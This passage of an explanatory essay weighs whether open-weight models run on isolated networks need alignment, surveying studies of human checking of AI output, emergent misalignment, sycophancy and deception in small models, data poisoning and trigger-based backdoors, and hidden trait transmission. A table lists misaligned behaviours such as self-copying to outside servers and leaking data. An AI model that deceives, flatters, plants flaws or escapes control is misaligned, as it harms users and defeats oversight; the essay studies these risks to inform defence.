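More fixes also give attackers more to study. The Firefox experiment worked because Mozilla had repaired the flaws in public. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends largely on how quickly repairs reach users, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains more overall. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. This would help against attackers using either hosted or offline models.

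Defenders of open weights also argue that serious attackers mostly prefer hosted models, which are stronger, faster and need no special hardware. The group that used Claude in 2025 is consistent with this claim, but the missing records make it hard to test more generally. The preference could also change, because it depends on how easily attackers can get what they want from a hosted service. Someone Anthropic has banned can currently take the same request to a company that hosts open-weight models. If those companies began to screen requests carefully, attackers would have a much stronger reason to run the models themselves.

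## Whether an isolated model needs to be aligned

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, but a model can also do harm that nobody asked for. It might tell a user what he wants to hear instead of the truth, or write a program with a security flaw and not mention it. Researchers call a model aligned if it does what its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it doesn't. For a model on a machine or network with no outside connection, there is a reasonable argument that alignment hardly matters:

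1. An isolated model can act only through its output and on its own machine.
2. People check the output before they act on it.
3. The models that fit on such machines are too weak to pursue harmful aims.
4. Misaligned behaviour there therefore does little damage.

The argument that an isolated model doesn't need to be aligned would be strongest for a system that is offline, has little human contact and controls nothing, but no documented system meets all three conditions. In existing installations, serious damage requires a harmful answer, a person who fails to notice the harm and a way for its effects to spread. There seems to be no public record of this happening on an isolated network, but evidence from elsewhere suggests that none of these steps is rare.

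### How output leaves an isolated network

People install a model to use its answers, often somewhere else. Suppose a programmer at a defence contractor uses a coding assistant on a closed network, and it writes a flawed function for deciding who may open a file. The team tests the program, approves it and installs it on other systems, some of them connected to the internet. Staff have then carried the model's mistake across the air gap, even though the model itself is still isolated.

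Medical advice has effects outside the computer as soon as a doctor acts on it. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* warns that doctors in clinics that run their own models may rely on them too much. It cites a trial in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI system. It adds that local hosting helps because the clinic controls the software and can require a doctor to acknowledge the advice before anything else happens. The clinic still depends on the doctor to read the advice carefully, though, because she can acknowledge it without doing so.

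The same problem could arise on a military network. An analyst might ask a model to summarise 200 reports, and the model might leave out the one that contradicts what her commander expects. Little public evidence shows how well militaries check such summaries, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

An isolated model can still affect more than one computer. If a ministry lets an agent run programs across its closed network, the agent can delete records or change settings on hundreds of computers without reaching the internet.

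### How well people check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. One common method was to compare the answer with other online sources, which a person on an isolated network can't do.

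Programmers have more reason to check, and many still don't check consistently. A 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, found that 96% of more than 1,100 professional developers did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always verified it before adding it to a project. Part of the reason is that agents write so much code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with it.

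*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. It identified "fleet operators", users who submit so many changes that they are probably running many agents. A person other than the author formally reviewed fewer than 30% of fleet operators' changes. For other users, review rates differed between changes with and without signs of AI use, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed the changes. The lower rate of review may therefore have more to do with the volume of changes than with AI use.

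A person who does check can still miss the problem. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 two-choice reasoning questions. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which the researchers had instructed to always argue for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

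| | Persuaded by the model that had always been right | Persuaded by the model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| Participants received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people did not learn to distrust a model that was wrong every time. The questions were hard, and students in a trial run got only 47% of them right, so people would probably catch mistakes that were more obvious. But participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so the experiment fairly imitates working offline.

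Some work on a closed network provides quick feedback. A programmer finds out within seconds if code won't run, but she may not find out for years that running code contains a security flaw. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who assume code is correct because it passes its tests, and who treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do.

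Checking also requires knowledge that the checker may not have. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. When the model's suggestion was wrong, participants adopted it 61% of the time. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 29% of the time, so more scepticism alone would not have helped participants much.

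Experts can also be misled by a model's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions shown to one group, and physicians in that group reasoned significantly worse. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small study of mostly nurses, who said they trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them.

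A trial with real patients had a more reassuring result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But researchers can't plant dangerous errors in a trial in real clinics to see whether doctors notice them.

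Organisations can help people check a model's advice more effectively. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians reviewed six cases, three of them with seriously wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice in each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Three other language models produced the ratings. A hospital running models offline could produce similar ratings with three open-weight models from different developers, if it had enough memory to run them.

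### Whether small models are too weak

The models people run on laptops seem too weak to carry out a long secret plan. Ellis found that a 27B model got stuck in loops and couldn't work unsupervised on his code, and a model that can't finish its assigned task is unlikely to finish a hidden one. This argument is much weaker for the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, which an organisation can run on a single air-gapped server, once completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network.

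However, a model can do harm without a plan. The clearest evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

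Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a class on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns the apparent bad intent behind the examples as well as the flawed code. They describe the resulting behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so a model too weak to pursue a goal could still show it.

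Emergent misalignment also occurs in small models. Betley and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it in chat models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. A model with half a billion weights fits on almost any phone. Turner and colleagues trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used the same data to fine-tune three copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. On 168 unrelated prompts, the copies gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time.

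Researchers disagree about how model size affects the risk. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 4 to 70 billion weights on 13 sets of training data and found no clear link to size.

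The choice of training data probably explains much of this difference. Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code led to no misaligned answers on the questions from earlier studies, although it increased discrimination on their own more detailed tests. Small models seem to generalise more readily from bad advice than from bad code. That matters to a clinic or bank that fine-tunes a small model on its own records, because those records contain advice, some of it wrong or out of date. But most experiments so far have used text written by another model, so it isn't clear how often ordinary mistakes in human records would have the same effect.

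Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and expressed each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become. On average, Ministral-3-14B moved 57% of the way to the worst possible score and Gemma-3-4B moved 22%. Deception increased in every model. Part of Ministral's change may reflect lost ability rather than misalignment, since it also did worse on ordinary tests.

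Qwen3.8-27B, a popular choice for home computers, moved only 0.1% of the way. The model might be unusually robust, or the training method might explain the result. The researchers trained small corrections to the weights, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers these didn't change the part that combines information from different tokens. Fine-tuning the model another way might give a different result.

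The danger may also be smaller than the most alarming examples suggest. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn the task before they become misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues are less confident in early stopping, because the skill and the misbehaviour were harder to separate in their tests on a 32B model.

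Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry could fine-tune a model to refuse less often and end up with one that deceives its users. Experiments by Betley and colleagues count against that particular example, because models they trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. A ministry would have more reason to worry if it trained a model on poor code or poor advice.

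Open-weight models can also be misaligned without further fine-tuning. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of failure in small open-weight models as released. Under pressure, Gemma-2-2B stated things it otherwise treated as false, which the researchers count as deception. Qwen3.5-2B gave in to users' mistaken beliefs, known as sycophancy. The researchers chose models that did badly on the relevant tests, so the study shows that small models can fail in these ways but not how many do.

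Sycophancy is a particular problem when the main safeguard is a person checking the model's output. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with a persuader's success, so a model that flatters its users may make them worse at spotting its mistakes.

The study by Chen and colleagues mainly tested whether AI agents could repair such failures. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them and improved on the results. They reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, with training runs of about 30 minutes on one data-centre processor. The repaired models scored somewhat lower at following detailed instructions, but the difference was within the margin of error. An isolated organisation could carry out repairs like these, but it would first have to discover that its model had the problem.

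### Behaviour planted during training

An attacker can also make a model misbehave by tampering with its training data, which is called poisoning. The most worrying result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker might publish web pages in which a rare phrase always precedes a certain kind of text. If a developer trains a model on those pages, it can learn to produce that kind of text whenever the phrase appears in a prompt. Ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the phrase, and a hash check will miss it too.

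Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they tested write gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison.

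A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is easy to plant and does little harm. In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No one has shown that 250 documents could teach a model with a trillion weights to do something subtle, such as adding a security flaw to one company's code. In another test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

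Most owners of local models face a simpler risk than web poisoning. Anyone can fine-tune a backdoor into an open-weight model and upload the result under an attractive name.

Inspecting the training data may not be enough to find a problem. In experiments reported in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. The effect seems to require both models to start from the same or a very similar original, so it probably wouldn't pass from Qwen to Llama. But output that leaves an isolated network can do harm in this way too, because somebody who trains a new model on the old one's harmless-looking answers might copy its faults.

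Much of the concern about hidden behaviour focuses on Chinese models, because they are so widely used. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It warned that the DeepSeek models' growing use might put developers, consumers and national security at risk, but described its findings as preliminary, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored when it answered in Chinese. In July 2026 it described GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and security as "mixed". CAISI had judged that model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier.

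Censorship shows that a developer can train a model to serve someone other than its user, and that this behaviour remains in the downloaded model. None of these findings is evidence of a backdoor, however. Anyone can find censorship by asking the right questions, whereas a well-designed backdoor is activated by a trigger that no tester would think to type.

Organisations that rely on published tests may also have to wait for them. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months. The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 came out much faster.

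An air gap makes a backdoor less useful to an attacker, who can't send the trigger over the internet, receive stolen files or give the model new instructions. It doesn't block a trigger that will appear in the model's input anyway, such as the name of a weapons programme or a phrase in a document that staff carry in. If the planted behaviour is to write flawed code, the attacker doesn't need a connection to the model, because the flaw will still be in the finished program when it is used elsewhere.

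### What isolation limits and what it removes

Isolation is a good defence against some kinds of misaligned behaviour and almost irrelevant to others.

| What a misaligned model might do | Does isolation prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Copy itself to outside servers | Yes, unless a person carries the copy out |
| Obtain more computing power | Yes, beyond what the isolated network has |
| Send private data to strangers | Mostly, though people can carry output out |
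| Damage files on its own network | No, if it runs as an agent with access to them |
| Put a flaw in a program | No |
| Mislead or flatter the user | No |

Only a very capable model could manage most of the behaviours that an air gap prevents. Small models are already capable of the last two. An air gap therefore protects least against the failures that are most likely in a weak model.

Isolation also makes faults harder to find. If a model gives a harmful answer once in every 10,000, a hosted service that gives a million answers a day produces 100 harmful ones on the first day, and its provider can search the records for a pattern. An isolated office where 200 people each ask five questions a day gets one harmful answer every two working weeks. Over three years it would get about 75, which could do far less damage than the hosted service's harmful answers over the same period, but each would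 look like a one-off mistake and staff would miss some of them. If 50 other isolated offices ran the same model, each might see the same fault without knowing about the others, unless someone passed on reports by hand.

Correcting a fault also takes longer at an isolated site. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. An isolated site whose model had the same fault would keep running that model until staff heard about the problem and carried in a replacement. Equipment that is hard to reach could run the faulty version for years.

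A ministry that runs an isolated model can keep its own records, test the model as often as it likes and limit what its agents can access. It can also examine the weights, which customers of a hosted service can't do. Haseeb and Tahir traced misaligned answers in their 3B models to a few attention heads. In the copy trained on risky financial advice, replacing the output of five heads with that of the original model reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% on a small set of prompts. This requires an unaltered copy of the model for comparison and staff who know how to apply the method, and few offices with a single workstation have such staff.

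How much alignment an isolated model needs therefore depends on its job. A model that sorts old documents into folders, with no power to delete them, can be fairly unreliable without doing much harm. A model that writes code for aircraft needs to be honest about what it has written, wherever it runs.

The developer can't make that judgement for the owner, because isolation is a property of an installation and not of the weights. A phone leaves flight mode after a plane lands, a hobbyist can plug a network cable into an offline computer, and a company can copy a model from a closed network to a public website in an afternoon. Someone who publishes weights can't control any of this, so the model has to be safe enough for connected use from the start. An owner also can't treat a good record in isolation as proof that the model is ready to be connected, because two years of sensible answers on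 a closed network is weak evidence of what the same model would do with a web browser and the company's passwords.
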